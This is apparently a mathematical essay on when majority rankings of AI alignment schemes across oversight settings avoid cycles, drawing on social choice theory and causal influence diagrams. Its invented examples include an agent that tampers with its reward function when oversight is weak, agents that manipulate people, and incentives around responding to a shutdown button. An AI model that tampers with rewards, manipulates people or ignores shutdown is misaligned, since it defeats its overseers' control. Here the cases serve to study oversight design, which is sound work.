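R comes last at the two weakest settings, M at the next two, and Q at the strongest, so no arrangement of the schemes on a line fits all these rankings. But each pair of schemes switches order only once. R overtakes M at $t = 0.375$ and Q at $t = 0.5$, and M overtakes Q at $t = 0.75$.

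The majority ranking is Q-R-M, the ranking at the median setting, $t = 0.45$. Q beats M by four votes to one, while Q beats R and R beats M by three to two. Single crossing therefore does not imply single-peakedness, and the converse also fails. Saporiti makes the same point with three rankings that follow the pattern Q-M-R, Q-R-M and R-M-Q. Only one other ranking, corresponding to R-Q-M, can be added to them without breaking single crossing, and the table also contains it.

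The majority ranking depends on which settings the designer includes. Adding $t = 0.05$ and $t = 0.15$ makes 0.2 the median setting and changes the majority ranking to Q-M-R. There is still no cycle, but M and R have swapped places, though neither scheme has changed. Replacing $t = 0.9$ with $t = 0.7$ in the original set leaves the median at 0.45, so the majority ranking stays the same.

If the designer leaves out $t = 0.9$, four settings remain, and the two in the middle are 0.2 and 0.45. With an even number of settings, a scheme beats another only if both middle settings rank it higher. Q is best at both, so it beats M and R. The middle settings disagree about M and R, which tie by two votes to two. When the number of voters is even, Rothstein's definition requires only that any option the representative voter prefers to another at least tie with it. Both middle settings are representative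 by this definition.

Two schemes may also have equal scores at the median setting, as Q and R would at $t = 0.5$. Q is then ahead at all the weaker settings and R at all the stronger ones. There are equally many of each, so Q and R also tie in the majority relation.

### When every scheme is best at some setting

In the modified example, M is never the best scheme, because it beats Q only when $t$ is above 0.75 and beats R only when $t$ is below 0.375. In the original example, each scheme is best at at least one of the five settings, and the profile is both single-crossing and single-peaked. Elkind and colleagues give the general result that a single-crossing profile is also single-peaked if every scheme is best at some included setting. The schemes then go on the line in the order they are ranked at the first setting.

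The proof shows that a valley would require the ranking of some pair to reverse twice. Suppose the first setting ranks $a$ above $b$ and $b$ above $c$, while a later setting $j$ has a valley at $b$, ranking both $a$ and $c$ above it. By assumption, $b$ is best at some setting $i$.

1. The first setting and setting $i$ both rank $b$ above $c$, and setting $j$ ranks $c$ above $b$. With only one reversal allowed, setting $i$ must come before setting $j$.
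2. The first setting and setting $j$ both rank $a$ above $b$, and setting $i$ ranks $b$ above $a$. With only one reversal allowed, setting $i$ must come after setting $j$.

Setting $i$ cannot come both before and after setting $j$, so there is no valley.

In the original oversight example, the designer could therefore read the line Q, M, R straight off the ranking at $t = 0.1$.

The result is useful even when some schemes are never best. In a single-crossing profile with an odd number of settings, the overall winner is the best scheme at the median setting, so a scheme that is never best cannot win. The designer can drop all such schemes without changing the winner or any comparison among the schemes that remain. Each remaining scheme is best somewhere, so the reduced profile is single-peaked. In the modified example, dropping M leaves only Q and R. In the version with N, dropping N restores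 the line Q, M, R. The theorem implies that every single-crossing profile without a common line includes a scheme that is never best, as both of these examples do.

### Increasing differences

A designer who wants to know that a family is single-crossing at every $t$, and not only at the settings tested, needs an argument about how the scores change. The usual one is called increasing differences. For every pair of schemes, the gap between their scores must move steadily in one direction as the parameter rises. If $x$ is the scheme that gains on $y$, this means

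$$s_x(t') - s_y(t') > s_x(t) - s_y(t) \quad \text{whenever } t' > t.$$

A gap that always rises can cross zero only once, so the pair's order reverses at most once. Saporiti credits the economists Paul Milgrom and Chris Shannon with the general result that increasing differences imply single crossing.

In the oversight example with the lower benefit for M, the gap between R and Q is $12t - 6$, the gap between R and M is $8t - 3$, and the gap between M and Q is $4t - 3$. All three rise with $t$. In general, the gap between two schemes rises at a rate equal to the difference in their harms, because stronger oversight prevents more harm from the more dangerous scheme. This also orders the schemes by harm, but the designer doesn't need to know the order in advance.

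Increasing differences are sufficient for single crossing but not necessary. A gap of −1, 3 and 1 at three successive settings crosses zero only once, although it falls at the end. If a score is the sum of several parts and the gap in each part rises with $t$, the total gap rises too. Single crossing in each part does not guarantee single crossing in the total, so checking benefit and harm separately is not enough. Suppose the gap in benefit is −1, 3 and 1, and harm contributes a further −1, −1 and −2. Benefit alone gives one reversal and harm alone gives none, but the total gap is −2, 2 and −1, which gives two.

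The main objection to using this condition for causal diagrams is that it is an assumption about scores that does not follow from the graph. Economists who assume increasing differences usually justify the assumption from their model. In one of Saporiti's examples, armies choose between a large territorial concession with a low risk of war and a small concession with a high risk. If a strong army prefers the large concession, a weaker one should too, because it can expect less from a war. Saporiti (2008), in *Strategy-Proofness and Single-Crossing*, an earlier version of the same paper, models how people choose a voting rule for future decisions. These people differ only in how likely they are to favour a proposal over the status quo, and that probability orders their rankings.

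A causal influence diagram provides no such reasons, because its arrows do not show whether a stronger overseer helps one scheme more than another. In the earlier tampering example, the order reverses once, at $t = 0.6$, where the score of the scheme with a modifiable reward function jumps from 0 to 4 and passes its rival's constant 3. Now suppose close checking also slows the work, so that each 0.1 of oversight above 0.6 reduces the value of the finished job by one point. If the agent's own reward for the job stays the same, it still prefers honest work to tampering. But the modifiable scheme now leads only when $t$ is between 0.6 and 0.7, so the order reverses twice even though the graph has not changed.

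A cycle can arise even if only one pair of schemes reverses order twice. In the feedback-delay example, A and B each fall behind C once as the delay grows. A and B are the only pair that reverses twice, with A ahead at delay 0, B at delay 1 and A again at delay 2.

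## Value restriction, which checks three schemes at a time

*A Possibility Theorem on Majority Decisions* (Sen, 1966) showed that majority rule can avoid cycles without the line of schemes that single-peakedness requires or the line of settings that single crossing requires. To apply its condition, value restriction, the designer checks whether each triple of schemes contains one that is never best, never middle or never worst among the three in any setting. Different triples can pass in different ways. The majority relation is transitive if every triple passes, the number of settings is odd and no scores tie.

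Sen presented the condition as more general than single-peakedness and than several conditions from the 1960s. Ken-ichi Inada had studied single-caved rankings, in which schemes get better with distance from a low point on the line, and rankings that keep two groups of schemes apart. Benjamin Ward had directly excluded the pattern of three rankings that produces a cycle.

### Why triples are enough

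With an odd number of settings and no ties, one scheme in every pair beats the other. Suppose the majority relation contains a cycle of four, where A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle of three. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. Any longer cycle can be shortened in the same way, so a majority relation with no cycle of three has no cycles.

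If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the settings must include three particular rankings. More than half the settings rank A above B and more than half rank B above C, so at least one does both and ranks the schemes A-B-C. By the same argument, some setting has B-C-A and another has C-A-B. In these three rankings, each scheme comes first once, second once and third once. If any scheme never takes one of these positions, at least one of the rankings is missing and the cycle cannot occur. The opposite cycle needs A-C-B, C-B-A and B-A-C, and the same reasoning excludes it.

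Elkind and colleagues prove the converse, that a triple which fails the test always contains one of these two patterns. In such a triple, each scheme takes each position in at least one ranking. If all six rankings occur, both patterns are present. Otherwise some ranking is missing, say A-B-C. A still comes first somewhere, so A-C-B must occur. B comes second somewhere, so C-B-A must occur, and C comes last somewhere, so B-A-C must occur. These three rankings are the second pattern.

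Value restriction covers both single-peaked and single-crossing profiles. In a single-peaked profile, of any three schemes, the one between the other two on the line is never ranked worst of the three. A single-crossing profile cannot contain either pattern, because no order of the pattern's three rankings lets each pair of schemes reverse at most once.

### Schemes that are never in the middle

A scheme may depend so heavily on one assumption that it never ranks in the middle of the three, because it is the best when the assumption holds and the worst when it doesn't.

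Let T be the scheme with a modifiable reward function from the tampering example. It scores 0 while the agent tampers and 4 once oversight is strong enough, at $t = 0.6$, that honest work earns the agent more reward than tampering. Let P be the version of current-reward optimisation that ignores future changes, which scores 3 at every $t$. Suppose question answering, Q, scores 2 under weak oversight because errors get through, 3.5 under moderate oversight, and 2 under strong oversight because checking every answer causes delays.

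| Oversight $t$ | Score of T | Score of P | Score of Q | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | P-Q-T |
| 0.4 | 0 | 3 | 3.5 | Q-P-T |
| 0.5 | 0 | 3 | 3.5 | Q-P-T |
| 0.7 | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | T-Q-P |
| 0.9 | 4 | 3 | 2 | T-P-Q |

T, P and Q each come last at some setting, so the schemes have no common line. The settings have no common line either, because comparing T with the others separates P-Q-T and Q-P-T from the two rankings that start with T, while comparing P with Q splits both of those pairs. But T is never in the middle, so no selection of these settings can produce a cycle. Here the majority ranking is Q-P-T.

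This depends on the agent switching sharply from tampering to honest work. Suppose it switches gradually instead, so that T scores 3.2 at $t = 0.6$, where P scores 3 and Q 3.5. The ranking there is Q-T-P. Together with P-Q-T at 0.2 and T-P-Q at 0.9, it forms a cycle in which P beats Q, Q beats T and T beats P. A designer who relies on a scheme being all or nothing therefore needs to check the values of $t$ around the switch.

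Inada's group-separable rankings extend the idea to more schemes. Any set of two or more schemes must split into two groups so that, in every setting, one whole group ranks above the other. Which group ranks higher can differ between settings. Elkind and colleagues illustrate this with people who rank cities first by continent, then by region and then by country. For alignment schemes, the split could come from a shared assumption. Suppose two schemes rely on a human judge who can spot bad arguments and two do not. If the first pair always ranks above the second when the judge is good and below it when the judge is poor, the order within each pair can vary freely. This allows eight rankings of the four schemes, and among any three schemes, the one without its partner is never in the middle.

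### One profile or every possible profile

A profile that fails value restriction can still have a transitive majority ranking. In the feedback-delay example, A-B-C became the majority ranking once it had three of the five votes, even though B-C-A and C-A-B still had one each.

*A counter example to the theorems of social preference transitivity* (Hou, 2022) presents the same pattern of five rankings as an exception to theorems by Inada and by Sen and Prasanta Pattanaik, both from 1969. The calculation is correct, but a single profile does not contradict the theorems, which concern domains. If a domain contains those three rankings, three voters could hold one each, and that profile has a cycle. Puppe and Slinko, and Elkind and colleagues, warn against confusing claims about a profile with claims about a domain.

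Value restriction is necessary as well as sufficient for a domain to rule out majority cycles. Suppose a domain fails value restriction because it contains the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Any odd number of settings above one can be written as $2s+3$. If $s+1$ settings have the first ranking, another $s+1$ have the second and one has the third, then A beats B by $s+2$ votes to $s+1$, B beats C by $2s+2$ to one, and C beats A by $s+2$ to $s+1$. The domain therefore allows a cycle for every odd number of settings above one.

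If all the rankings that a family of causal diagrams can produce satisfy value restriction, no choice of settings can create a cycle, even if some are repeated. If the rankings violate value restriction, some three settings will produce a cycle. Passing the test on a sample of settings guarantees this only for selections from that sample, because an untested value of $t$ may produce a new ranking, as $t = 0.6$ did in the example with the gradual switch.

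A designer who has fixed the list of settings in advance needs less than value restriction. *A simple proof of Sen's possibility theorem on majority decisions* includes a weaker condition that is both necessary and sufficient for avoiding cycles. One exact test for a triple works by cancellation. Two settings with opposite rankings, such as A-B-C and C-B-A, cancel each other in every comparison, so the designer can remove them in pairs. Let $x$, $y$ and $z$ be the numbers of A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B left after subtracting their opposites. The winning margins are then

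$$A \text{ over } B: x-y+z, \qquad B \text{ over } C: x+y-z, \qquad C \text{ over } A: -x+y+z.$$

A cycle in this direction occurs exactly when all three margins are positive, which means that each of the three numbers is smaller than the sum of the other two. In the five-setting profile they are 3, 1 and 1, so there is no cycle. If the designer adds two settings with C-B-A, they become 1, 1 and 1, and the cycle returns, with every comparison decided by four votes to three. (If all three margins are negative, the cycle runs the other way.)

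### How many rankings each condition allows

For three schemes, value restriction allows at most four of the six rankings, because excluding one scheme from one position removes one ranking from each of the two cyclic patterns. The other two conditions also allow at most four rankings of three schemes, but the limits differ when there are four or more schemes.

Researchers conjectured that no cycle-free domain could be larger than a single-peaked one, but in 1980 Ki Hang Kim and Fred Roush found a domain of nine rankings for four schemes. Peter Fishburn later gave a general recipe for large domains, which for four schemes produces

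A-B-C-D, A-C-B-D, C-A-B-D, A-C-D-B, C-A-D-B, C-D-A-B, C-D-B-A, D-C-A-B and D-C-B-A.

The recipe combines two kinds of restriction. B is never best in the two triples that contain both A and B, and C is never worst in the two that contain both C and D. The maximum for four schemes is nine rankings, according to Puppe and Slinko's *Maximal Condorcet domains. A further progress report* (2024).

| Schemes | All rankings | Single-peaked on one line | Single-crossing, at most | Any cycle-free domain, at most |
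|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 24 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| 5 | 120 | 16 | 11 | 20 |
| 6 | 720 | 32 | 16 | 45 |
| 7 | 5,040 | 64 | 22 | 100 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 128 | 29 | 224 |

The figure of 224 comes from a recent computer search. Fishburn's recipe gives 222 for eight schemes, so it is no longer the best at that size.

Value restriction therefore allows more rankings than the other two conditions, but the share of all possible rankings it allows falls quickly, from two thirds with three schemes to about half a percent with eight. A designer who compares four schemes and finds ten different rankings knows, without checking any triple, that some selection of settings has a cycle. A low count doesn't rule out a cycle, since three rankings are enough for one. Even a small domain may be impossible to extend without allowing a cycle. Puppe and Slinko give an example with four rankings of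 five schemes, A-B-C-D-E, C-A-E-B-D, D-B-E-A-C and E-D-C-B-A, to which nobody can add a fifth ranking.

### Testing a table of scores

Suppose a designer has these invented scores for four schemes at five feedback delays.

| Delay | A | B | C | D | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $d = 0$ | 7 | 8 | 5 | 2 | B-A-C-D |
| $d = 1$ | 2 | 8 | 6 | 4 | B-C-D-A |
| $d = 2$ | 1 | 6 | 5 | 7 | D-B-C-A |
| $d = 3$ | 4 | 7 | 6 | 3 | B-C-A-D |
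| $d = 4$ | 9 | 7 | 5 | 2 | A-B-C-D |

The four schemes form four triples. B always ranks first or second overall, so it is never worst in the three triples that include it. In the remaining triple, the order at successive delays is A-C-D, C-D-A, D-C-A, C-A-D and A-C-D. C is never worst, so the table satisfies value restriction and no selection of these delays gives a cycle. With $m$ schemes there are $m(m-1)(m-2)/6$ triples, or 120 for ten schemes, which a computer can easily check. Puppe and Slinko point to an online tool that checks domains of four, five or six options.

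The designer may still want to know whether the profile has a line of schemes or of settings, because either one gives a quick way to find the winner. The test for a line of schemes starts with the ends, which must be A and D because only they ever come last. At $d = 4$ the ranking is A-B-C-D, so C cannot lie between A and B, where it would form a valley, and must go next to D. But at $d = 2$ the ranking is D-B-C-A, so C cannot lie between D and B and must go next to A, which means no line fits both rankings.

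So a never-worst scheme in every triple does not guarantee a common line. Kenneth Arrow proposed this weaker form of single-peakedness, in which the line may change from one triple to the next. For $m$ schemes, it allows at most $2^{m-1}$ rankings, the same maximum as a single line. In *Arrow's single peaked domains, richness, and domains for plurality*, Markström, Riis and Zhou (2024) counted the domains (sets of allowed rankings) that reach this maximum. For nine schemes, they found 1,066,496, counting domains that differ only in the names of the schemes as one. Only one of these domains comes from a single line.

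Elkind and colleagues describe a fast algorithm for single crossing. It uses the distance between two settings, which is the number of pairs of schemes whose order is reversed between them. In a single-crossing order, no pair reverses more than once, so the distance between two settings is the sum of their distances to any setting between them.

1. Choose two settings with different rankings, such as $d = 0$ and $d = 1$. They disagree about A and C and about A and D, so their distance is 2. Put them at positions 0 and 2 on a line.
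2. Place the other settings. The setting $d = 2$ is at distance 4 from $d = 0$ and 2 from $d = 1$. Since $4 = 2 + 2$, it belongs beyond $d = 1$, at position 4. The setting $d = 3$ is at distance 1 from both, so it belongs between them, at position 1. The setting $d = 4$ is at distance 1 from $d = 0$ and 3 from $d = 1$, so it belongs on the other side of $d = 0$, at position −1.
3. Read off the order of the delays, which is 4, 0, 3, 1, 2.
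4. Check that the distance from the first setting in this order grows by exactly the length of each step. The distances are 1, 2, 3 and 5, and the steps are 1, 1, 1 and 2, so the profile is single-crossing.

The median setting is $d = 3$, and its ranking, B-C-A-D, is the majority ranking. A and C would reverse twice if the settings were ordered by delay, so a designer who tested only that order would have missed that the profile is single-crossing. If a setting fits nowhere in step 2, the profile is not single-crossing. For example, in the three-delay profile with a cycle, every distance is 2, so no distance is the sum of the other two.

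### Ties and missing comparisons

If the number of settings is even and no scores tie within a setting, value restriction still rules out cycles in which every win is strict. Puppe and Slinko prove this by adding one more setting. With an even number of votes, each win in such a cycle is by at least two votes, so the cycle remains after adding any ranking from the domain. But the number of settings is then odd, and the result for odd numbers rules out such a cycle. Pairs can still tie, however, and those ties need not be transitive, as with $t = 0.3$ and $t = 0.9$ in the original oversight example.

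Ties within a setting cause more trouble. Elkind and colleagues cite an example from Fishburn with five voters, each of whom can be treated as a setting. One setting ranks the schemes B-A-C, two rank them C-B-A, and two rank A first with B and C tied behind it. A beats C by three to two, C beats B by two to one, and B beats A by three to two, which forms a cycle. If the designer breaks both ties in favour of B, B is never worst and the majority ranking is B-A-C. Breaking both in favour of C leaves the cycle in place. The proof from overlapping majorities fails in the original example because only two of the five settings rank C above B, and neither ranks A above C.

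When the designer applies value restriction, tied schemes must therefore count as taking every position the tie covers. B and C, tied behind A, each count as both middle and worst. All three schemes in Fishburn's example then take every position somewhere in the profile, so the profile fails the test. Even with ties counted this way, Sen's original theorem requires an odd number of "concerned" individuals for every triple, meaning those who are not indifferent among all three options. *Describing Sen's Transitivity Condition in Inequalities and Equations* (Hou, 2022) restates the theorem.

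Sen and Pattanaik found that a domain with ties guarantees at least one unbeaten scheme, whatever the number of settings, only if every triple satisfies at least one of value restriction, limited agreement and extremal restriction. Hou sets out these three conditions.

Limited agreement means that the triple contains two schemes $x$ and $y$ such that no setting ranks $y$ above $x$. Then $x$ does at least as well as $y$ against the remaining scheme $z$, so if $y$ beats $z$, $x$ does too, and $z$ cannot complete a cycle by beating $x$. In the oversight example, any triple that contains M and its inferior version N satisfies limited agreement, even if the third scheme ties with one of them at some settings.

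Extremal restriction means that if any setting has the strict ranking $x$-$y$-$z$, every setting that puts $z$ above $x$ must have the reverse ranking, $z$-$y$-$x$. The majority relation, including its ties, is guaranteed to be transitive for any number of settings only if the domain meets this condition in every triple. The original oversight example fails the condition because it has M-Q-R at $t = 0.3$ and R-M-Q, rather than R-Q-M, at $t = 0.9$.

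Pass-or-fail scores always satisfy extremal restriction because they never give a setting three different levels. Such scores could come from testing whether a diagram contains a certain path. The majority relation then ranks schemes by the number of settings in which they pass. If $x$ passes in seven settings and $y$ in five, the settings where both pass cancel out and $x$ wins by two votes. However, the designer no longer distinguishes between schemes that pass at the same setting.

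Some settings may leave two schemes uncompared, for example because the designer cannot calculate one of the scores. Suppose one setting ranks only A above B, another only B above C, and a third only C above A. Each scheme then beats the next by one vote to none, which makes a cycle. The test for triples does not apply, because no setting ranks all three schemes. The designer can prevent such cycles by counting a win only when more than half of all the settings support it. At least one setting then supports both of any two wins, and the original proof works again. The same rule removes the cycle in Fishburn's example because C no longer beats B, but it leaves B and C undecided.

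Missing comparisons also make the other tests harder. Elkind and colleagues report that deciding whether incomplete rankings could be filled in to become single-peaked on some line is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. The check is fast if the designer has already chosen a line.

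## Whether a causal diagram makes each comparison reverse only once

A designer who relies on single crossing at untested settings needs a reason to expect each pair of schemes to change order at most once as the parameter rises. The arrows of a causal diagram provide that reason only in a narrow case. Adding probabilities to the diagram covers more cases, as long as the parameter affects the scores through a single variable. If it acts through two, majority rankings can form a cycle even when each pathway alone would satisfy single crossing.

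### Diagrams that only gain arrows

Suppose that raising a parameter only adds arrows to a scheme's diagram. The parameter might be the number of computer systems an agent has permission to change, where each permission adds arrows from the agent's decision to other variables. A scheme counts as safe at a given parameter value if its diagram admits no control incentive on a variable that the designer wants left alone, such as the reward function. In a diagram with one decision, the path test determines whether the scheme is safe. New arrows can create a path but cannot break an existing one, so each scheme is safe up to some threshold and unsafe from then on.

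Suppose scheme A stops being safe at three permissions and scheme B at six. With fewer than three permissions both are safe, with three to five only B is, and with six or more neither is. Over the eleven settings from zero to ten permissions, B is ahead three times, A never, and they tie eight times. The scheme with the higher threshold never falls behind, so no pair reverses. Pass-or-fail scores cannot produce a cycle even without thresholds, but a designer who knows the thresholds also knows the order at every untested setting.

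The drawback is the number of ties. One way to break them is to count the variables on which each diagram admits a control incentive, with fewer being better. These counts can only rise as the diagrams gain arrows, but they can rise at different times:

| Permissions | Count for A | Count for B | Count for C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | A-B-C |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | B-C-A |
| 3 | 7 | 8 | 6 | C-A-B |

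This is a Condorcet cycle, even though no diagram loses an arrow. The guarantee therefore holds only if the designer asks a yes-or-no question about each diagram.

### New information links can make old ones useless

The choice of yes-or-no question also matters. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) gives graphical tests for four kinds of incentive. The test for control incentives depends only on whether a path exists. The other three depend on which observations are useful to the agent, and a new observation can make an older one redundant.

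Everitt and colleagues use an exact test for this. Let $\mathrm{Pa}^D$ be everything the agent observes before decision $D$, and let $U^D$ be the utility nodes that the decision can affect. The agent can ignore an observation $X$ without loss if

$$X \perp U^D \mid (\mathrm{Pa}^D \cup \{D\}) \setminus \{X\}.$$

In words, once the decision and the agent's other observations are fixed, the graph has no open path through which $X$ could carry information about utility. They proved that, for a diagram with one decision, this test identifies every observation that can be shown to be useless from the graph alone.

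They also mention that designers may want an agent to have an incentive to respond to its shutdown button. Suppose the user's wishes affect both whether the user presses the button and how much utility the agent gets from carrying on. If the agent sees only the button, it has reason to respond because the button is informative. Adding an arrow that lets the agent observe the user's wishes directly makes the button redundant as information, so the diagram no longer admits an incentive to respond to it. A third arrow, from the button directly to utility, restores the incentive. This arrow could represent a penalty for carrying on after the user has pressed the button.

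As the diagram gains arrows, the agent at first cannot see the button, then can see it, and then also sees the user's wishes. This scheme passes at the first setting, fails at the second and passes again at the third. A rival scheme can fail, pass and fail at the same settings, so the order of the two schemes can reverse twice.

The same thing can happen with the value of control, which is what an agent would gain if it could set a variable freely. The test for value of control deletes useless information links before looking for a path. An agent would gain from a more reliable button if it saw only the button, but not if it saw the user's wishes.

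With several decisions, the graph may not be enough to determine which observations are useful. In *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, Carey, Lee and Evans (2024) note that a complete test exists when the agent remembers its important past observations. For other agents, they proved that some of the conditions in a proposed test are necessary and left the rest open.

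### Shifts in the probabilities of one variable

Many parameters change a diagram's probabilities and leave its arrows in place. Suppose the parameter $t$ changes only the distribution of one variable $Z$, which the schemes do not influence. Let $g(z)$ be the amount by which scheme $x$ outscores scheme $y$ when $Z$ has the value $z$, and let $p_t(z)$ be the probability of that value at setting $t$. The expected gap between the schemes is

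$$G(t) = \sum_z g(z)\,p_t(z).$$

$G$ changes sign at most once if two assumptions hold. First, $g$ changes sign at most once as $z$ rises, say from negative to positive. Second, raising $t$ shifts $Z$ upwards in likelihood-ratio order, meaning that for any $t' > t$ the ratio $p_{t'}(z)/p_t(z)$ never falls as $z$ rises. Samuel Karlin published general results of this kind in 1968. Athey (1998), in *Comparative Statics Under Uncertainty*, studied how far a stronger assumption about payoffs can make up for a weaker one about probabilities, and vice versa.

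The proof is short. Let $r$ be the ratio $p_{t'}(z)/p_t(z)$ at the lowest $z$ where $g$ is positive. Moving from $t$ to $t'$ multiplies the probability of each value where $x$ is ahead by at least $r$, and the probability of each value where $x$ is behind by at most $r$. So

$$G(t') = \sum_z g(z)\,\frac{p_{t'}(z)}{p_t(z)}\,p_t(z) \;\ge\; r\sum_z g(z)\,p_t(z) = r\,G(t).$$

If $x$ is ahead at $t$, it is still ahead at $t'$.

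For example, let $Z$ be the skill of the human judge, which is higher under stronger oversight. Suppose debate scores 2 less than question answering with a poor judge, 1 less with a fair judge and 3 more with a good one.

| Oversight | Poor judge | Fair judge | Good judge | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −1.2 |
| Moderate | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Strong | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

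When oversight goes from weak to moderate, the three probabilities change by factors of 0.5, 1.33 and 3. When it goes from moderate to strong, the factors are 0.33, 0.75 and 2. In both cases the factors increase from the first probability to the third, so debate overtakes question answering once and stays ahead.

A comparison can reverse more than once if the judges improve only in a looser sense than the likelihood-ratio order. Suppose the gap between two schemes is −2 with a poor judge, 3 with a fair one and 1 with a good one, where it is smaller because both schemes work well. These gaps change sign only once. At the first setting all judges are poor, at the second half are poor and half fair, and at the third half are poor and half good. No judge gets worse from one setting to the next, but the expected gaps are −2, 0.5 and −0.5, so the comparison reverses twice. The last step breaks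 the likelihood-ratio order because it cuts the probability of a fair judge to zero while leaving that of a poor judge unchanged. If the gap itself rises with the judge's skill, any upward shift in skill is enough to ensure that the comparison reverses at most once.

The result also holds for any number of schemes. If the rankings under poor, fair and good judges are single-crossing in that order, so are the rankings at every level of oversight, apart from possible ties.

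A causal diagram can confirm some of the conditions for this argument. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent's policy cannot change the distribution of a variable that is not downstream of its decision. The diagram therefore shows whether a scheme's agent could influence the judge's skill, but not whether the gap changes sign once or whether the probabilities shift in the right order.

The gap at each value of $Z$ must also stay the same as $t$ changes. It does if the agent observes $Z$ before it acts. If the agent has to guess $Z$, it may change its behaviour when the odds change. The tampering agent in the earlier example cannot know whether the overseer will catch it. It switches to honest work at $t = 0.6$, which raises the scheme's score from 0 to 4 in cases where the overseer would have missed the tampering.

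*Aggregating the Single Crossing Property* (Quah and Strulovici, 2012) shows that the conclusion still holds under changes of this kind if the gap between the scheme and its rival never falls as either $t$ or $z$ rises. The tampering example meets this condition, because the gap goes from −3 to 1 and stays there. The variant in which close checking slows the work does not meet it, because the gap later shrinks, and the order reversed twice there.

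### What signs on the arrows can establish

A designer who cannot estimate probabilities may still know the direction of an effect. Wellman (2013), in *Qualitative Probabilistic Networks for Planning Under Uncertainty*, replaces the numbers in an influence diagram with signs. An event $A$ has a positive influence on $B$ if

$$\Pr(B \mid A, x) \ge \Pr(B \mid \bar{A}, x)$$

for every combination $x$ of the other causes of $B$, where $\bar A$ means that $A$ does not occur. Signs multiply along a chain, so two negative arrows in a row make a positive influence. When two paths run side by side, matching signs keep their sign, but a plus and a minus combine to a question mark.

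The epidemiologists Tyler VanderWeele and James Robins developed similar rules for causal graphs. In *Causal Diagrams*, an arrow gets a plus sign only if intervening to raise the cause never lowers the distribution of the effect, whatever values the effect's other causes take. If any arrow on a path is unsigned, the sign of the path is undefined.

These signs can show that a scheme's score rises or falls with the parameter. If one scheme's score rises and another's falls, the gap between them moves in only one direction, so the pair reverses at most once. If both scores rise, the gap can go up and down, so the signs do not show whether the pair reverses more than once.

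Another kind of sign describes the gap directly. Renooij and van der Gaag (1998), in *Decision Making in Qualitative Influence Diagrams*, say that two variables $A$ and $B$ have a positive additive synergy on utility if, whatever the other variables are,

$$u(ab) + u(\bar a\bar b) \ge u(a\bar b) + u(\bar a b).$$

Rearranging gives $u(ab) - u(\bar a b) \ge u(a\bar b) - u(\bar a\bar b)$, so the advantage of $a$ over $\bar a$ is at least as large when $b$ holds as when it does not. If $a$ and $\bar a$ are two alignment schemes and $b$ is a high value of the parameter, this is the increasing differences condition without numerical values for the schemes or the parameter.

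Their example is a child who may have tonsillitis and a doctor who may remove the tonsils. If the child has tonsillitis, the outcome is worth 0.5 with the operation and 0.2 without it. If the child doesn't, the outcome is worth 0.5 with the operation and 1 without it. The operation helps in one case and hurts in the other, so its influence on utility is marked "?". But the synergy between tonsillitis and the operation is positive, since 0.5 + 1 is more than 0.2 + 0.5. When the probability of tonsillitis is $p$, the advantage of operating is $-0.5 + 0.8p$, which crosses zero once, at $p = 0.625$. The sign of the synergy alone proves that there is at most one crossing, but finding its location requires the numerical utilities.

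An expert who cannot score debate or question answering might still be confident that better judges help debate more than question answering. This judgement, together with a plus sign on the arrow from oversight to the judge's skill, would show that the ranking of the two schemes reverses at most once as oversight gets stronger. But the judgement is an extra assumption, because the arrows don't imply it. Renooij and van der Gaag say that in practical applications such signs come directly from experts in the field.

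Signs are least informative when a decision has both benefits and harms. In Wellman's main example, a doctor can test for a disease and can treat it, and both the test and the treatment carry risks. The doctor has eight possible strategies, and the signs rule out five of them. For instance, testing and then withholding treatment whatever the result is worse than doing nothing, however common the disease is. The remaining three are to do nothing, to treat without testing, and to test and treat only if the result is positive. Which of these is best depends on numbers such as how common the disease is, so the signs alone cannot settle it. This suggests that signs will often be enough to show that one alignment scheme is worse than another at every setting, but will be less informative about pairs that do change order.

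Liu and Wellman (2013), in *Incremental Tradeoff Resolution in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks*, use numerical probabilities only where signs conflict. One of their methods removes the variables behind the conflict step by step, and the other calculates bounds from approximate networks. Both reduce computation, but they need a network with all its probabilities specified, so the designer must still estimate every one.

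### Two pathways with different timing

A longer feedback delay reduces a scheme's benefit, because the agent works from stale feedback. But it can also reduce the harm, because an agent that learns late how people react has more trouble manipulating them. The table gives invented figures for benefit minus harm under three schemes.

| Delay | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $d = 1$ | 8 − 5 = 3 | 4 − 2 = 2 | 3 − 2 = 1 | A-B-C |
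| $d = 2$ | 6 − 5 = 1 | 4 − 1 = 3 | 3 − 1 = 2 | B-C-A |
| $d = 3$ | 4 − 2 = 2 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 3 − 0 = 3 | C-A-B |

No benefit or harm rises with the delay. On benefits alone, A would always come first, and B and C would swap places once. On harms alone, A would always come last, and C would never do worse than B. Each pathway alone satisfies single crossing, but the net scores form a cycle.

A and B are the pair that reverses twice, with net gaps of 1, −2 and 1. A's benefit falls steadily, while its harm stays at 5 until the delay reaches 3. At a delay of 2, A's agent is working from stale feedback but can still manipulate people. If A's harm had fallen from 5 to 2 one step earlier, its net scores would be 3, 4 and 2. A would beat B at every delay, and the majority ranking would be A-B-C. The cycle therefore depends on when each effect begins, which the arrows and their signs do not show.

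The designer can still use the graph to list the pathways. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) describes how to split total value into a sum of local terms. Each variable that contributes value gets its own value node, with arrows from that variable and from the variables it directly causes. The designer then knows which terms to compare, but not how large they are.

### A condition on the ratio of two gaps

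The sum of two comparisons that never reverse can reverse infinitely many times. In an example from Quah and Strulovici, $\sin(s) + 2$ is always positive and $-2$ is always negative, but their sum, $\sin(s)$, keeps changing sign.

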